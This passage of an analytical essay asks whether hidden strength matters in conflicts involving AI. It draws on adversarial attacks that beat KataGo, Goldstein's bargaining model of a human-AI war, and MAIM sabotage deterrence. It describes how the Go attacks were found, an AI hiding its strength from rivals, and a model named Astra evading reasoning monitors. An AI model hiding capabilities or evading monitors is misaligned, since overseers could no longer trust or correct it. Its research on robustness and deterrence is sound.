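Experiments with Go programs come closer to measuring how much value a surprise loses when it is revealed. Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on KataGo, which was the strongest program available to the public.

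The researchers trained an attacking program by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could see how the copy would respond to any position, but not its internal workings. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and that attacker lost all 1,000 games.

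The first attack stopped working once KataGo was repaired to counter it, but the researchers then trained a second attacker against the repaired program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97 percent of games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to play much better than the best humans. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected its mistake only one move before losing the ring.

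Even amateurs could beat the attacker at Go, so KataGo's general strength was a very poor guide to how it would do against this one opponent. A general test of two AI systems might be just as misleading about the outcome of a conflict between them if one had found a weakness in the other.

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of 400 games against the improved KataGo, again at 4,096 positions per move. In that setting, exposure reduced an adaptable attacker's chance of winning by about 50 percentage points, from 97 to 47 percent, and would have eliminated nearly all of that chance for an attacker that couldn't adapt.

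Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more thorough defences. One was further training on ring positions. In another, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. They also built a new program with a different type of neural network, to see whether the weakness came from the type KataGo uses. The table compares the win rates of existing attacks with those of newly trained ones. The figures in brackets are the number of positions the defender examined per move.

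| Defence | Existing attack | Newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| More of the same, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| More positions added, to May 2024 | Not given | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 81% (512), 42% (65,536) |
| Different type of network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The two figures for the nine rounds come from different attackers. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring, but one got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recovering. That attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, though it worked less well when KataGo searched further.

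Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But the final attacker needed only 26 percent of the computing used to train the final defender, and the attacker that won 81 percent of its games needed less than 5 percent. The defences increased the computing needed for an attack but did not make attacks impossible.

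A surprise loses more of its value when the opponent can generalise from it well. A human player who has seen the ring attack can easily learn to avoid every version of it. KataGo learned to avoid the versions it trained on but kept losing to slightly different ones. If other AI systems learn the same way, showing a surprise to one of them would give away less than showing it to a person.

The experiments also favoured the attackers by letting them practise against an exact copy of the defender for as long as they liked. Few states could get a copy of a rival's military system. When Wang and colleagues used the ring attacker against two other Go programs without retraining it, it won only 6.1 percent of games against one and 3.5 percent against the other. But a Go expert on the team learned the method by studying the attacker's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than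 90 percent of the time without computer assistance.

These results are all for Go programs from 2022 to 2024. Tseng and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and colleagues, from the same period, that a network combining the two types was harder to beat with ring positions but still vulnerable. Go programs trained since then may no longer have this weakness.

### Why secrecy might matter more with AI

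No AI system has fought a war, so arguments about how much secrecy would matter in a war involving AI are conjecture, even when they start from measured results. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* makes the most detailed case that hidden strength would be a serious problem. It applies Fearon's bargaining model to a conflict between humans and AI systems that have broadly human capabilities, their own goals and roughly as much power as humans.

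Goldstein argues that the two sides would probably disagree about who would win. There is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of victory. The fighting might be over control of information and computer networks, which has few precedents, and AI systems often behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar surroundings. Two neighbouring countries, by contrast, have often fought each other before, with weapons both understand.

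Goldstein also considers the objection that the two sides might still agree on the odds if the outcome is equally hard for both to predict. He replies that AI systems and humans may analyse the same evidence very differently, and that humans may be overconfident because they are used to thinking of AI as a tool. He also thinks bluffing may have a larger effect than usual when nobody knows much about AI capabilities.

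Most of these are reasons why an AI system's strength would be hard to estimate, but that alone doesn't mean the system would lose strength by revealing it. It would lose strength only if its advantage consisted of things the other side could counter if it knew about them. A wide gap in skill might create this kind of advantage. The Germans could not prepare for artificial harbours because they didn't know they were possible, and a much more capable planner might have many options of this kind. KataGo's weakness is a small example. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did.

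But a wide enough gap in ability would make secrecy unnecessary. A professional Go player can reveal their plan to a beginner and still win. The ring attacker depended on its secret because it was weak at everything else. If this pattern holds outside Go, secrecy would matter most to an AI system that was about as capable as its opponents, or to one that was less capable but knew of a weakness in them.

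Rapid change could give an AI system another reason to hide its strength. Goldstein notes that AI systems have sometimes improved suddenly on particular tests as developers trained them with more data and computing power. AI systems may also increasingly help to build their successors. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 30 percent this year and will be 70 percent next year. If A proves this to B, B may prefer to fight now, with a 70 percent chance of winning, rather than bargain next year from a much worse position. A could promise not to use its new strength, but B would have little reason to trust the promise.

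In this case the dangerous information is A's future strength, not the details of how A would fight. A perfect zero-knowledge proof would hide those details but still give B a reason to attack. Proving strength without revealing the details helps in most of the disputes in earlier sections, but it would not help here unless the two sides also had a way to enforce a promise.

### Why it might matter less

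The simplest reason to expect secrecy to add less to an AI system's strength is that other AI systems will be looking for the same things. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a company's best model finds a flaw, a freely available one may well be able to find it within a year. Rediscovery would make the secret less valuable even if the company never used or revealed it.

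The measurement covers only cyber tasks. Software is public, and anyone can search it with the same tools, but a war plan depends on facts about one's own forces that a rival doesn't have, so two equally skilled systems might not come up with the same plan. The measurement also leaves out models that companies use internally and haven't released.

A second reason is that rivals can test an AI system in ways they cannot test an army. They can run a program thousands of times under identical conditions and reset it after each run. An army can fight a realistic trial battle only at great expense, and it learns from the experience.

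But the Go experiments show the danger of such openness. The researchers needed only to play against a copy of KataGo and check how it would respond to find the ring attack. If A gave B the same access to its military AI to measure the system's strength, B could also use that access to train an attacker. A would do better to limit the number of test runs, choose tasks unlike those of a real war, or have a trusted outsider run the tests and report only the scores. Each precaution would also make the results less informative about a war.

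AI systems might also be able to prove more about themselves than human governments can. Clifton points out that partial disclosure will often be worthwhile when full disclosure is not. If a side could reveal its military strength without revealing its secret technology, the usual unraveling would lead every side to disclose its strength. He also warns that revealing only strength may be difficult.

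Some evidence counts against such proofs, at least for now. Goldstein emphasises that people can learn little about an AI system's plans by examining it. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's written reasoning as it works. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote. These findings come mainly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Secure copies that inspect each other, and other forms of conditional disclosure, would require much better inspection tools.

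The evidence is strongest for computer attacks. Testers have measured AI systems' general ability to find software flaws, and their tests did not expose any flaw that a military was relying on. An owner could therefore show a growing part of an AI system's strength in this area without losing it. There is no comparable evidence for plans or for knowledge of a particular rival's weaknesses.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

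*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can deter each other from trying to dominate the world through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. This deterrence may depend on the kind of strength that is hardest to show. The paper calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

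The possible measures increase in severity. A state would begin by spying on the project. It might then have hackers or insiders covertly sabotage a model's training, and later launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's power supply or cooling. The most severe measures are physical strikes on the data centre.

Martin Libicki gives three conditions for intimidation: a capability exists, its owner would use it, and it would hurt. Different threats on the ladder can fall short on different conditions. A state with long-range missiles can easily prove that it could destroy a building, but its rival may doubt that it would dare, particularly if the rival has nuclear weapons. Quiet sabotage carries less risk of war, so a threat to use it is more believable. But the saboteur can't show that its hackers have access to the data centre without giving the rival a chance to shut them out.

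Suppose an AI project is worth 10 to B if it succeeds and costs 4 to attempt. A has secret access that gives it a 70 percent chance of ruining the project. If B knew this, it would expect to lose 1 on average and would not start. But B thinks A's chance is only 20 percent, so it expects to gain 4 and goes ahead. If A reveals its access, B removes it, and A's chance of ruining the project falls to the 20 percent B assumed. If A keeps the access secret, it can still sabotage the project, which may stop or delay it, but it has not deterred B from starting.

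Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack that everyone would notice, but a saboteur would have to act before its rival reached a goal that is hard to define. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't reliably tell how close a rival is, so a state might act too late or attack a harmless project.

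Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't require perfect observation and that the alternatives are worse. The first point is reasonable. In the example, B would stay out if it thought the chance of sabotage was over 60 percent, so A wouldn't need to convince B of the exact figure. But A would still have to raise B's estimate from 20 percent to more than 60 without showing how it would get in.

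A secret-producing skill could make that possible. If A could regain access 65 percent of the time after B had made repairs, it could reveal one way in, let B close it, and still deter the project. A might have to break in several times to convince B, and B could treat the first intrusion as an attack. B would also be using its own AI tools to look for the same flaws. It is unknown whether any state could keep getting back into a well-defended data centre. AISI's results can't settle this, because its ranges have no defenders and the model starts inside the network.
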